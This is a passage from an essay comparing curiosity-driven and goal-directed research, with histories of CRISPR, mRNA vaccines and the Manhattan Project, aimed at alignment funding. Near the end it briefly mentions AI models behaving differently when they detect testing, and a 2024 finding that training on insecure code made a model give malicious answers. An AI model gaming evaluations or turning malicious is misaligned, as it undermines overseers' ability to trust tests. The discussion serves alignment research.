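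The historian Michel Morange, in *What history tells us XXXVII. CRISPR-Cas*, describes CRISPR editing as the result of an "explosive encounter" between two research programmes, one of them the study of the mysterious repeats. On this description, Flexner's argument accounts for about half of what happened. The researchers trying to edit genomes had a clear goal and had already built two working tools, but they had not been looking in the immune systems of bacteria. Even their tools contained parts that others had found in microbes.

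In 2012 two groups showed that purified Cas9 could cut DNA in a test tube at a place they chose. Virginijus Siksnys in Vilnius submitted his paper first, but the journal *Cell* rejected it within six days, and it came out elsewhere in September. Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, of the University of California, Berkeley, published in June. They also joined the two pieces of RNA into a single guide, which made the system easier to use.

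Nobody could be sure that CRISPR would work in human cells, which keep their DNA tightly packaged in a nucleus and have genomes about a thousand times larger than a bacterium's. Earlier attempts to transfer another bacterial system had failed. Feng Zhang at the Broad Institute had already adapted the plant-bacterium proteins for mammalian cells. He heard a talk on CRISPR in February 2011 and began trying it in human cells almost immediately. His first version worked weakly, partly because the Cas9 he had chosen clumped inside the nucleus. He switched to the *S. pyogenes* version and tested different forms of tracrRNA. In January 2013, Zhang and George Church of Harvard published separate papers on editing in human cells, and several other groups followed within weeks.

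### The quarrel over Lander's history

Vence reports in *"Heroes of CRISPR" Disputed* that Lander's article did not disclose the Broad Institute's interest in the patents, and that Doudna called his description of her laboratory's work "factually incorrect". Genotopia's *A Whig History of CRISPR*, a blog post by a historian of science, notes that Lander gives Zhang and Church about a page but introduces Doudna in the middle of a sentence about Charpentier. The post argues that he praised little-known pioneers partly to make Doudna and Charpentier look like two contributors in a long series. Doudna and Charpentier shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for genome editing.

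If the critics are right, Lander made the step from the test tube to human cells look too large. This would strengthen the case for basic research a little, since more of the achievement would lie in understanding how the bacterial system worked. The criticism has little bearing on his account of Mojica, whom the historian was glad to see get some credit. In *What history tells us XXXIX. CRISPR-Cas*, Morange objects to a different distortion, arguing that later scientists failed to cite the three 2005 papers properly.

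Lander's conclusion is also stronger than his evidence. He writes that medical breakthroughs often come from "completely unpredictable origins". In 1993 no one could have predicted that CRISPR research would lead to genome editing, but by 2008 two people had predicted this use in print, four years before anyone made it work.

### What patients have gained

In late 2023 British and then American regulators approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR medicine, for sickle-cell disease, an inherited disorder in which deformed red blood cells block blood vessels and cause severe pain. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming stem cells and use Cas9 to disable a switch that normally shuts down the foetal form of haemoglobin after birth. They then destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least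 a year without a severe pain crisis. The American list price was $2.2 million, and the chemotherapy carries risks, including infertility.

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave the first personalised treatment of this kind to a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood. They used a base editor, a modified Cas9 attached to an enzyme that changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. The team designed and made the treatment for his mutation in about six months. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed half as much of one of his medicines. With only one patient and no comparison group, nobody can say exactly how much the editing contributed. It is easier to credit CRISPR with the speed, because adapting the treatment to his mutation mainly required a new guide.

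### Optogenetics

Optogenetics, a way of controlling nerve cells with light, has a similar history. Peter Hegemann studied how *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga, swims towards light. Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026) explains that he suspected the alga's light sensor was also an ion channel, a gate in the cell's outer membrane that lets charged particles through. He and Georg Nagel identified the proteins responsible, channelrhodopsins, which open in blue light. Other cells given the gene for a channelrhodopsin also became sensitive to light.

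In 2005 Karl Deisseroth's group put the gene into nerve cells from rats and made them fire with flashes of light, timed to the millisecond. Two years later the method worked in the brains of living mice. Neuroscientists could already see which cells were active during a behaviour, and now they could switch chosen cells on to find out which of them caused it. The Nobel Assembly's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026* (2026) names Deisseroth, Hegemann and Nagel as the winners. So far the method has mainly benefited research, although AJMC's *3 Scientists Share Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for Optogenetics* (2026) mentions trials that aim to restore vision.

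Here too, other people already wanted the tool. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote in 1979 that neuroscience needed a way to control one type of nerve cell without affecting the others, and he later suggested using light. In 2002 Gero Miesenböck's group made nerve cells respond to light with proteins from fly eyes, but the method was slower than the later algal one and needed several genes. When Nagel and Hegemann described the most useful of the algal proteins in 2003, they noted that it could be used to activate animal cells with light.

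In *U.S. is likely to lose its edge in scientific research* (2026), the chemist Mattanjah de Vries uses that year's Nobel Prizes to defend curiosity-driven research. He concedes that most of it leads to nothing practical, but argues that funders have to pay for the failures because they "can never know" which projects will succeed. He is right about CRISPR before 2005, but by 2008 it was a very good bet for a well-informed funder, as channelrhodopsin was by 2003.

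### The five questions

1. What did the researchers want? None of the early CRISPR researchers was trying to edit genomes, which supports Flexner's first premise. Mojica wanted to solve a puzzle, and after the revolution he said of gene editing, "it's not my business." But Vergnaud wanted to trace germs and Horvath to protect dairy cultures, so much of the work was practical research with an unexpected second use. Hegemann wanted to know how an alga sees.
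2. Was an honest impact story available? Mojica had none for medicine in the 1990s, since he did not know what the repeats did. A funder who insisted on a story would probably have backed Horvath and Vergnaud and turned Mojica away. However, the scientists who discouraged Mojica thought that repeats were common and unlikely to repay study, which is a judgement about scientific interest. Dropping the demand for impact stories would not have helped him with reviewers who thought that.
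3. How long was the lag? It was 26 years from Ishino's repeats to edited human cells, and 36 to an approved medicine. From the discovery of what CRISPR does, it was only eight years to human cells. Channelrhodopsin went from its description in 2003 to nerve cells in two years.
4. What was the counterfactual? Three groups worked out the function of CRISPR in the same year, two showed programmable cutting in 2012, and several edited human cells within weeks of one another, so no single person was essential. Mojica might not have got there much sooner with more money, because he needed the databases to grow. Without CRISPR altogether, people would have gone on improving zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs. Sangamo even took a zinc-finger treatment for sickle-cell disease into trials, aimed at the same genetic switch as Casgevy. CRISPR made editing cheap enough for thousands of laboratories, but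 some patients would probably have had gene-editing treatments without it.
5. Who spotted the use? Marraffini and Sontheimer, who studied the bacterial system, were the first to propose editing in other organisms. Zhang and Church, who already worked on altering genomes, were the first to publish it in human cells. Zhang had earlier helped to develop optogenetics as a student in Deisseroth's laboratory, so he had practice at putting a microbe's protein to work in animal cells.

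## Messenger RNA research before the COVID-19 vaccines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is the short-lived copy of a gene that a cell reads to make a protein. In December 2020 regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines for use in people, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and one from Moderna, both against COVID-19. In Anchorage Daily News' *A gamble pays off in spectacular success* (2020), Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, called their development "a beautiful story of fundamental basic research."

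For years, reviewers turned down much of the research on messenger RNA. But unlike Fermat or Mojica, most of the researchers they turned down were openly trying to make medicines or vaccines.

### How an mRNA vaccine works

1. Scientists take the genetic sequence of a protein on the virus's surface. For the coronavirus this is the spike, which the virus uses to enter cells. They make a DNA version of the sequence, and an enzyme copies it into many strands of mRNA.
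2. They enclose the mRNA in tiny droplets of fat, called lipid nanoparticles, for injection into a muscle.
3. Cells take in the droplets, read the mRNA and make the spike.
4. The immune system learns to recognise the spike, so it can respond quickly if the real virus arrives.
5. The cells break the mRNA down. It never enters the nucleus, where they keep their DNA.

Manufacturers of older vaccines had to grow viruses or proteins in large cell cultures. An mRNA vaccine can be adapted to a new virus by changing the RNA sequence. Researchers saw this advantage early. In 1990 Philip Felgner and his colleagues injected mRNA into muscle and found that the muscle made the protein it encoded. Three years later another group used mRNA to provoke an immune response in mice against an influenza protein. By then someone could have written an impact story for mRNA vaccines. But researchers still had to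 control the body's reaction to foreign RNA, deliver the mRNA into cells, and stabilize the shape of the viral protein.

### The immune reaction

Many viruses carry their genes as RNA, and the immune system treats unfamiliar RNA as a sign of infection. Injected mRNA therefore caused inflammation, and cells made little protein from it.

Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, had wanted to use mRNA as a medicine since she was a student in the 1970s. According to Rockefeller University's *Katalin Karikó*, the appeal was that mRNA could supply any missing protein and then disappear, as a drug does. She joined the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in 1989 to work with the cardiologist Elliot Barnathan, and they got human cells to make a protein that helps break down blood clots. She also hoped to repair the brain after a stroke (Medical Xpress, 2023). In 1997 she met Drew Weissman, an immunologist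 who wanted a vaccine against HIV, and offered to make the mRNA for it.

They gave the mRNA to dendritic cells, which alert other immune cells to pathogens. The dendritic cells made the HIV protein but also released inflammatory signals. The Nobel Prize's *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023) notes that this seemed useful at first, because activated dendritic cells are better at activating other immune cells. Someone who only wanted a vaccine might have accepted the inflammation. Karikó wanted to use mRNA to replace missing proteins, and inflammation was a defect for that purpose, so she set out to remove it. It became clear only later that vaccines also needed the inflammation removed.

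Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues (2005), in *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors*, compared how dendritic cells respond to RNA from different sources. Bacterial RNA provoked a strong reaction, while most mammalian RNA provoked very little. Mammalian RNA contains many more chemically modified building blocks, so the team made RNA in the test tube using modified blocks in place of some standard ones. In dendritic cells taken directly from blood, only changes to uridine, one of the four standard blocks, prevented the reaction. One successful replacement was pseudouridine, a rearranged form of uridine that biochemists had known since 1951. In dendritic cells grown in the laboratory, three to six modified blocks in a strand of 1,571 measurably weakened the reaction, and 14 to 29 roughly halved it.

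In 2008 the team reported that mRNA with pseudouridine also produced more protein in cells and in mice. The COVID-19 vaccines use a close chemical relative of pseudouridine. Upworthy Science's *The Inside Story of Two Young Scientists Who Helped Make Moderna's Covid Vaccine Possible* credits this improvement to Jason Schrum, an early Moderna employee.

### Delivery into cells

Enzymes in the body quickly destroy bare mRNA, and cell membranes repel it. In 1978 researchers got mRNA into cells by trapping it in liposomes, hollow spheres of fatty molecules. Felgner, then at the drug company Syntex, later made a positively charged lipid that holds the negatively charged mRNA and fuses with the cell membrane. Karikó used the resulting product, lipofectin, in her experiments, but it had side effects in living animals.

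With substantial funding from the Canadian government, Pieter Cullis's laboratory at the University of British Columbia got around this problem by using lipids whose charge depends on acidity. In an acidic solution, they are positively charged and bind to the mRNA. In the bloodstream, they become neutral, which makes them less toxic. A cell that takes in a nanoparticle encloses it in an acidic compartment, where the lipids become positively charged again and help the mRNA escape.

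Drug companies then screened large numbers of these lipids, often for purposes other than vaccines. In 2018 regulators approved patisiran, which treats an inherited degenerative disease by using nanoparticles to carry a gene-silencing RNA to the liver. Cytiva, a supplier to the industry, says the years spent on that drug gave mRNA vaccines a head start. Meanwhile, Karikó and Weissman had been testing one carrier after another. Their group used lipid nanoparticles to make a Zika vaccine that gave mice and monkeys lasting immunity.

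### The shape of the spike

The spike protein changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell. A vaccine should show the immune system the protein's pre-fusion shape, since antibodies against that shape are better at stopping the virus. But the protein easily changes to its later shape on its own.

Barney Graham, who moved from Vanderbilt University to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2000, met this problem in another virus. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) causes serious lung infections in infants, and a vaccine tested in 1966 had made some children sicker when they caught the virus. In 2013 Graham, Jason McLellan and their colleagues showed that RSV's fusion protein made a much better target in the shape it has before fusing with a cell.

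The researchers also worked on MERS, a coronavirus that spread from camels to people and killed about a third of those infected. Luck helped, as the title of The Irish Times' *How a lab scientist's bad cold led to the 'marvel' mRNA vaccine* suggests. HKU1, a milder coronavirus, had caused the cold, and in 2016 the researchers published the structure of its spike before it fuses with a cell. They then learned to hold a coronavirus spike in that shape by replacing two of its amino acids with stiffer ones. Both mRNA vaccines use the same two changes.

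Journals rejected Graham's work on the coronavirus spike protein five times because reviewers questioned its relevance. Yet his laboratory worked with Moderna before 2020 so that they could develop a vaccine quickly when a pandemic came. Fauci's description is fair if "basic" means that the group was trying to understand how viral proteins behave. But the group chose which proteins to study because it wanted vaccines, so the work was use-inspired basic research, like Pasteur's.

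### Rejected grants and a slow reception

Karikó applied repeatedly for grants in the 1990s, and reviewers rejected every application. Penn demoted her in 1995. Her department chair later reproached her every year for adding nothing to the department's "dollars per net square footage" of laboratory space, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was 'not of faculty quality'* (2023). Much of this comes from her memoir, but two doctors who had worked with her at Penn told the newspaper that her account of repeated rejection was accurate.

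The 2005 breakthrough changed little at first. *Nature* rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*. For a long time after another journal published it, other scientists cited it only a few times a year. Karikó and Weissman waited for conference invitations, but none came. Karikó asked Penn for her old rank back in 2009 and was refused, and she left for BioNTech in 2013. Penn has since earned more than $1 billion from licensing the pair's patents.

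Weissman also remembers that most of their joint applications failed. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *How a Researcher 'Clinging To the Fringes of Academia' ...*, he says reviewers told them that mRNA "will not be a good therapeutic, so don't bother." Drug companies and investors weren't interested either. However, the work did receive some public money, since the 2005 paper acknowledges three NIH grants.

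Derrick Rossi, then at Harvard, was one of the few who saw what the modified mRNA could do. In 2010 he reported using it to turn mature cells back into something like embryonic stem cells. His result attracted far more attention than the earlier work on modified mRNA and helped launch Moderna.

### Public money before 2020

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, tried to measure how much the US government had spent. They began with 121 patents on the vaccines' essential parts, listed 205 researchers connected with those inventions, and traced the researchers' grants. They found $337 million of directly relevant public money between 1985 and 2019, in 2022 dollars:

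| Source | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA, which prepares for health emergencies | $148 million | Moderna's Zika vaccine, from 2016 |
| Department of Defense | $72 million | Vaccine development and trials at CureVac and Moderna |
| NIH | $116 million | $89 million for basic and translational research, $27 million for clinical trials |

Very little of this funding came early. The search found directly relevant NIH funding in only one year from 1985 to 2001, and it was less than $1 million. In 2019 NIH spent more than $10 million. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began investing in DNA and RNA vaccines in 2011 to protect soldiers from infectious diseases. About two-thirds of the total therefore came from agencies that wanted vaccines and found the impact story for mRNA convincing enough to fund the research.

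The true total is probably much higher. Lalani and colleagues left out spending by private companies and other countries, as well as $5.9 billion in NIH grants they judged only indirectly related. Other researchers searched more broadly and estimated that NIH spent $943 million on mRNA vaccines alone. Both that estimate and Lalani and colleagues' total are much smaller than the roughly $31.6 billion that the US government spent on the two vaccines during the pandemic, mostly to buy doses. Because Lalani and colleagues started from patents behind a success, their total also omits whatever the same agencies spent on equally promising vaccines that failed.

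### Trial results and funding since

Weissman writes in Scientific American's *Messenger RNA Therapies Are Finally Fulfilling Their Promise* that the vaccines were more than 90% effective in large trials. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people, 8 people in the vaccine group developed COVID-19, compared with 162 in the equally large placebo group, a reduction of 95%. Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people had 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, a reduction of 94%. By one estimate, COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year.

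This record has not secured the field's funding. In 2025 the US government cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for influenza vaccines, and BARDA began to wind down 22 other mRNA projects. In The Free Press' *mRNA deliverance, dud or danger*, founders of mRNA companies say that the government's hostility is driving investors away. *A short history of messenger RNA vaccines' long road* recounts that in February 2026 the US drug regulator refused to consider Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine, then reversed its decision.

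NIH grants have held up better so far. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, 2026) counted 178 active grants in late 2025, worth $1.65 billion over their lifetimes. Of this, $968 million was for research on viruses, $512 million for general RNA technology and $75 million for cancer.

### An impact story that reviewers did not believe

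Flexner's argument depends on researchers being unable to explain how their work would be useful. Karikó could explain this, and did so repeatedly in her grant applications. Her case is therefore better evidence that funders are bad at judging impact stories than that they should stop asking for them.

The reviewers had reasons to doubt mRNA. In the 1990s it broke down easily and caused inflammation, and nobody had a safe way to deliver it. DNA vaccines seemed more promising because DNA is more stable. They worked in small animals but had disappointing results in people, probably because DNA has to enter the nucleus as well as the cell. A panel that ranked the two by the plausibility of their impact stories would have reasonably but wrongly chosen DNA.

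Karikó's impact story was also only partly right. She expected mRNA to replace missing proteins, and Weissman expected it to prevent HIV, for which researchers were still seeking an RNA vaccine in 2025. The first great success was against a virus that neither of them had heard of at the time. They were right that cells would make a useful protein from mRNA if it could be delivered without itself provoking a strong immune reaction. A funder who asks for an impact story would do better to examine the proposed mechanism closely than to hold the applicant to a particular disease.

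As with Mojica, dropping the demand for an impact story might not have helped Karikó, because her reviewers doubted that mRNA could work at all. She kept going because Barnathan, and later the neurosurgeon David Langer, found her a place when no panel would fund her. Her case supports giving individual scientists some money to back colleagues on their own judgement, though one famous mistake can't show how often reviewers are wrong.

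### The five questions

1. What did the researchers want? Karikó, Weissman and Graham wanted treatments or vaccines, which counts against Flexner's first premise. Curiosity mattered more a generation earlier. Biologists discovered mRNA while studying bacteria infected with viruses, and the enzyme that manufacturers use to make it comes from a bacterial virus called T7.
2. Was an honest impact story available? Yes, from the early 1990s, although its authors were wrong about which diseases would come first. By 2011 it was good enough for DARPA.
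3. How long was the lag? It was 27 years from the first mRNA vaccine in mice to the first authorised one, 15 from the modified building blocks and seven from the RSV protein. The pandemic shortened the last stage. Without it, companies would have had less money and less reason to hurry.
4. What was the counterfactual? Other groups were studying the same immune reaction, and one reported in 2004 that uridine-rich RNA sets it off, so somebody else might well have found the remedy. It does seem to have mattered. CureVac used unmodified mRNA, and its COVID-19 vaccine was only about 48% effective, though a lower dose and newer variants may explain some of the difference. Without any mRNA vaccines, people would still have had others. Britain authorised the one from Oxford and AstraZeneca, which uses a modified cold virus, four weeks after Pfizer's, but it was less effective in trials. It is harder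 to say what the neglect cost. More money for Karikó in 1995 might have brought the 2005 result forward, but she would then have had to wait for better nanoparticles.
5. Who spotted the use? Largely the people who did the research. Karikó had medicine in mind from the start, and went to work for one of the companies that made the vaccines. Hertz needed a Marconi to see what radio waves were for, whereas Karikó needed someone to believe her.

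## Programmes built against a deadline: the atomic bomb and Operation Warp Speed

Fermat and Mojica had no deadline, but many alignment researchers believe they have one, because AI systems may become dangerous within a few years whether or not anyone has learned to align them. Their situation is more like that of two goal-directed programmes: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

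### From fission to the first bomb

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus. To their surprise they found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass turns into energy. Other physicists soon showed that each split also releases neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, they create a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb.

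Physicists already had much that a bomb-maker would need: a theory of the nucleus, the equation relating mass to energy, and particle accelerators that could make tiny samples of new elements. But they had no way to get enough of the right material. Uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but it makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1% heavier, so separating the two is very hard.

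Plutonium offered a way round this. It can also sustain an explosive chain reaction, and chemists can separate it from uranium because it is a different element. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues in California first made it in the winter of 1940–41 by bombarding uranium in an accelerator.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission |
| 1939 | President Roosevelt appoints a committee to study it |
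| October 1941 | Roosevelt approves an expanded effort |
| December 1942 | Physicists in Chicago achieve the first controlled chain reaction |
| May 1943 | The Army takes over the remaining civilian research |
| July 1944 | The Los Alamos laboratory abandons its first design for a plutonium bomb |
| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test, the first atomic explosion |

*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that by May 1942 the government was funding five ways of producing bomb material. Three separated uranium-235, by spinning uranium gas in a centrifuge, pumping it through fine barriers, or bending the paths of the atoms with magnets. The other two made plutonium in a reactor, with either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons down. Nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale, so the scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all five. They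 gave up on the centrifuge within about a year and on heavy water soon afterwards.

The builders did not wait for one stage to finish before starting the next. The Chicago reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. Yet work on the enormous plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, began only six months after builders broke ground on the pilot plant in Tennessee, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

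Some of the necessary knowledge did not exist when the project began. Chemists had to design Hanford's plutonium extraction process using experiments on millionths of a gram of plutonium. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that often splits without being hit by a neutron. They had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, but neutrons released by this splitting would have set off the reaction before the pieces met, and the bomb would have fizzled.

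The laboratory switched to implosion, which uses a shell of explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer had been working on the method with a small group since 1943, although many colleagues doubted it would work. A year after the switch, an implosion bomb exploded in the Trinity test.

The Manhattan Project met its technical goal, but it had begun as a race against a German bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test. The German programme had never come close to building a bomb. The two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people.

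### How wartime managers chose what to fund

The Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, ran much of the early fission research. It also paid for radar, rockets, penicillin and dozens of other projects, and spent $536 million in all. Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. James Conant, president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. He wrote that during the war "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account."

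Bush's organisation made an exception for fission. In 1940 it paid universities to measure fission's basic properties, although his committee disagreed about whether the work had any military use. It consulted a group of physicists from outside the field, who recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but warned that useful results would probably take years. Bush was willing to fund research with a doubtful impact story when the stakes were high enough, but he kept the programme to a few hundred thousand dollars until research in Britain and America made a bomb look feasible.

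OSRD usually set the problem and left the method to the researcher. A contractor agreed to study a given question and report by a certain date, often within six months, on the understanding that promising work would continue. Bush called this "giving a man his head". Many of the best projects began when specialists met officers who knew a problem from the field, so somebody had usually worked out the impact story before there was a contract. Open Philanthropy's guide to 21 areas of alignment research similarly provides part of the impact story for its applicants.

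OSRD's managers still misjudged some routes. They expected chemists to synthesise penicillin, but manufacturers learned to produce it in bulk from mould first, and by June 1945 they were making enough each month for about 650,000 patients. Fear that synthesis would succeed may have discouraged companies from building plants for natural penicillin. OSRD also supported research on more than 14,000 compounds in the search for a malaria drug. The most valuable result, chloroquine, came too late for the war, and the army relied on atabrine, which companies had sold before the war.

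### Operation Warp Speed

In February 2020 Peter Navarro, an adviser to President Trump, called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines. The government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, according to the congressional audit office GAO's report *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The trade publication BioCentury notes that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval in under four years. The first Americans outside the trials received a Covid-19 vaccine on 14 December.

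Operation Warp Speed supported eight vaccines and publicly named six, according to Gross and Sampat's *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021). Moderna and Pfizer used mRNA. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used a harmless virus to carry a coronavirus gene into cells. Novavax and Sanofi made the viral protein itself and added a substance to strengthen the immune response. If one technology had failed, the other two might still have worked.

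The programme saved time mainly by overlapping steps that companies usually take in sequence. A company normally waits for trial results before making a vaccine in bulk, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed took on much of the financial risk, so companies could manufacture doses during the trials and throw them away if the vaccine did not work. Some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type, but all checked safety and antibody levels in small groups before starting large trials.

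The government had committed about $13 billion to Operation Warp Speed by the end of 2020. One estimate put the cost of the pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, more than a thousand times as much, so it was worth risking a good deal of waste to get a vaccine sooner.

Production fell behind. The programme's chief scientist had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, about ten times the actual number. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million. US regulators authorised three of the six named vaccines within a year and Novavax's in 2022, but never authorised AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's.

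### The five questions

1. What did the researchers want? Hahn and Strassmann wanted to know what uranium turned into, which supports Flexner's first premise. Nearly everyone in the two programmes was working towards the eventual use.
2. Was an honest impact story available? Leo Szilard had one for atomic energy five years before fission. He thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and applied for a patent, but did not know which element would sustain it. He hoped to raise money to test the elements one by one, and found little support. In December 1938, the month of Hahn and Strassmann's discovery, he told the British Admiralty that his patent was useless. Within weeks he had changed his mind.
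3. How long was the lag? It was six years and seven months from fission to Trinity, and eleven months from the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence to the first authorised vaccinations in the United States. Older research had made the second interval possible.
4. What was the counterfactual? Several laboratories confirmed fission within weeks, and a group in Paris had nearly found it first, so the discovery would not have waited long. The bomb might have. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it had spies' reports on the American design. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine, only an advance order, so at least one vaccine would probably have arrived about as soon without Warp Speed. The programme mattered more for Moderna and for the number of doses.
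5. Who spotted the use? Physicists spotted it at once. Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning Roosevelt about it.

### Old knowledge and new

On one reading, deadline programmes rely on knowledge that earlier research has built up. In July 1945 Bush argued that the government should fund basic research in peacetime, partly because OSRD had relied so heavily on what scientists already knew. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) illustrates the same point with the COVID-19 vaccines, which drew on years of research into mRNA. Warp Speed looked for vaccine candidates that had a chance of entering trials by the end of 2020, which ruled out any that still needed a major discovery.

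If this is right, a field without such a stock cannot copy these programmes, however much money it has. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, and in 2025 researchers were still looking for one that worked. The need was obvious and scientists had identified the virus, but they did not know how to produce an immune response that would stop it.

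The other reading is that directed work is what succeeds under a deadline. Physicists following their own interests would have gone on studying fission, but they are unlikely to have built a factory to make plutonium by the kilogram. Chemists and physicists solved the problems of plutonium and implosion because the bomb required it.

Directed work can also add to the stock of knowledge. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) examines about 590 wartime medical contracts from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which cost roughly $21 million. Research on the subjects OSRD had supported, such as antibiotics and steroids, grew rapidly after the war, especially where few people had worked on them before 1940. Papers from the programme were nearly four times as likely as others on the same subject in the same year to be among the most cited 1%.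 OSRD chose leading scientists, which may explain part of the difference. Much of the benefit came in the 1950s and 1960s, which would be too late for a field with a real deadline.

Both readings rest mostly on programmes that succeeded. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, Gross and Sampat list as an open question whether any crisis programmes have failed. The War on Cancer, which also took inspiration from the Manhattan Project, is an obvious candidate.

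The history suggests that deadline programmes produced new knowledge when somebody could say fairly precisely what was missing. In 1942 physicists could list the properties of plutonium they needed to measure. A directed programme could have helped even Szilard in 1934, because a systematic search through the elements would have reached uranium and might well have revealed fission years earlier. Research is much harder to direct when nobody can say what to look for.

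### What alignment has to draw on

Alignment researchers have some advantages over the people who built the bomb. They can experiment on real AI systems, copy them, rerun them and often read every number inside them, whereas Los Alamos had very little plutonium to study until 1944. Developers can make current models behave as intended most of the time. Researchers can also borrow ideas from statistics, cryptography, economics and neuroscience.

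AI alignment researchers have no equivalent of the theory of fission. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in England, calculated how much uranium-235 would sustain an explosion. Their answer, less than a kilogram, was far too low, since a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms. However, the calculation identified what physicists had to measure, and better measurements corrected it. Nobody can yet calculate what goals a model will end up with from a description of its training, and researchers disagree about which measurements would help.

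How closely alignment resembles the Manhattan Project therefore depends on which AI systems are being aligned. For agents about as able as human experts, researchers can name many of the missing pieces, such as a way to stop a model from behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested. A directed programme could work on those now. For systems far beyond human ability, researchers agree less about what is missing, and the field looks more like atomic energy in 1933. A funder who expects such systems within a few years may have to attempt a directed programme anyway, but would have little reason to expect it to go as well as the Manhattan Project did.

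### Clear tests of success

Both programmes had a clear test of success. The Trinity bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The vaccine trials compared the number of COVID-19 cases in vaccinated and placebo groups, and the US regulator had said in advance that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective. Unlike plutonium, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

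The physicists did skip the full test for one design, the uranium gun, because they understood it so well. The first one they exploded was the bomb over Hiroshima. Alignment researchers can't rely on theory in this way either.

Intermediate tests also mattered. OSRD could run five methods at once because its managers could measure how much material each produced and drop the ones that fell behind. A funder who backed five approaches to alignment would find it much harder to tell which to drop. Proxy tasks are meant to supply such measurements, but they help only as far as today's models resemble future ones. Where proxy tasks fail, the funder has to judge which impact story is most plausible, and Karikó's reviewers got that judgement wrong for years.

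## Accidental discoveries inside goal-directed programmes

People working towards a definite goal also make unexpected discoveries, which Flexner associated with researchers free to follow their curiosity. In the 1960s and 1970s the US government spent heavily on a search for viruses that cause cancer in people. The search mostly failed, but it helped develop the methods that scientists later used to identify HIV. In 2024 a small group of alignment researchers was studying whether AI models can describe their own behaviour. They found by accident that training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

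### The hunt for a human cancer virus

In 1911 Peyton Rous reported that something smaller than a bacterium could pass a tumour from one chicken to another. Most cancer researchers paid little attention to viruses until the 1950s, when Ludwik Gross and others found some that caused leukaemia in mice. The polio vaccine had just shown what a well-funded campaign against a virus could achieve. As the historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project, it had also left many virologists needing a new problem. If viruses caused leukaemia in people too, a vaccine might prevent it.

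The first step in this impact story was weak, because nobody had shown that a virus caused any human cancer. Congress still provided an extra $1 million for the research in 1958, according to Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. In 1964 the National Cancer Institute (NCI) set up a Special Virus Leukemia Program with $10 million. The National Cancer Act of 1971 began the War on Cancer, and NCI's total budget rose from $181 million to $378 million in three years. The virus programme received $36 million in fiscal year 1971 and $49 million the next year, according to Wade's *Special Virus Cancer Program* (1971).

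MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery* puts the cost of NCI's cancer-virus research at more than $6.5 billion over 15 years, in 2017 dollars, more than the cost of the Human Genome Project. That figure probably covers more than the programme itself, since 15 years of spending at the 1972 rate would total about $4.3 billion.

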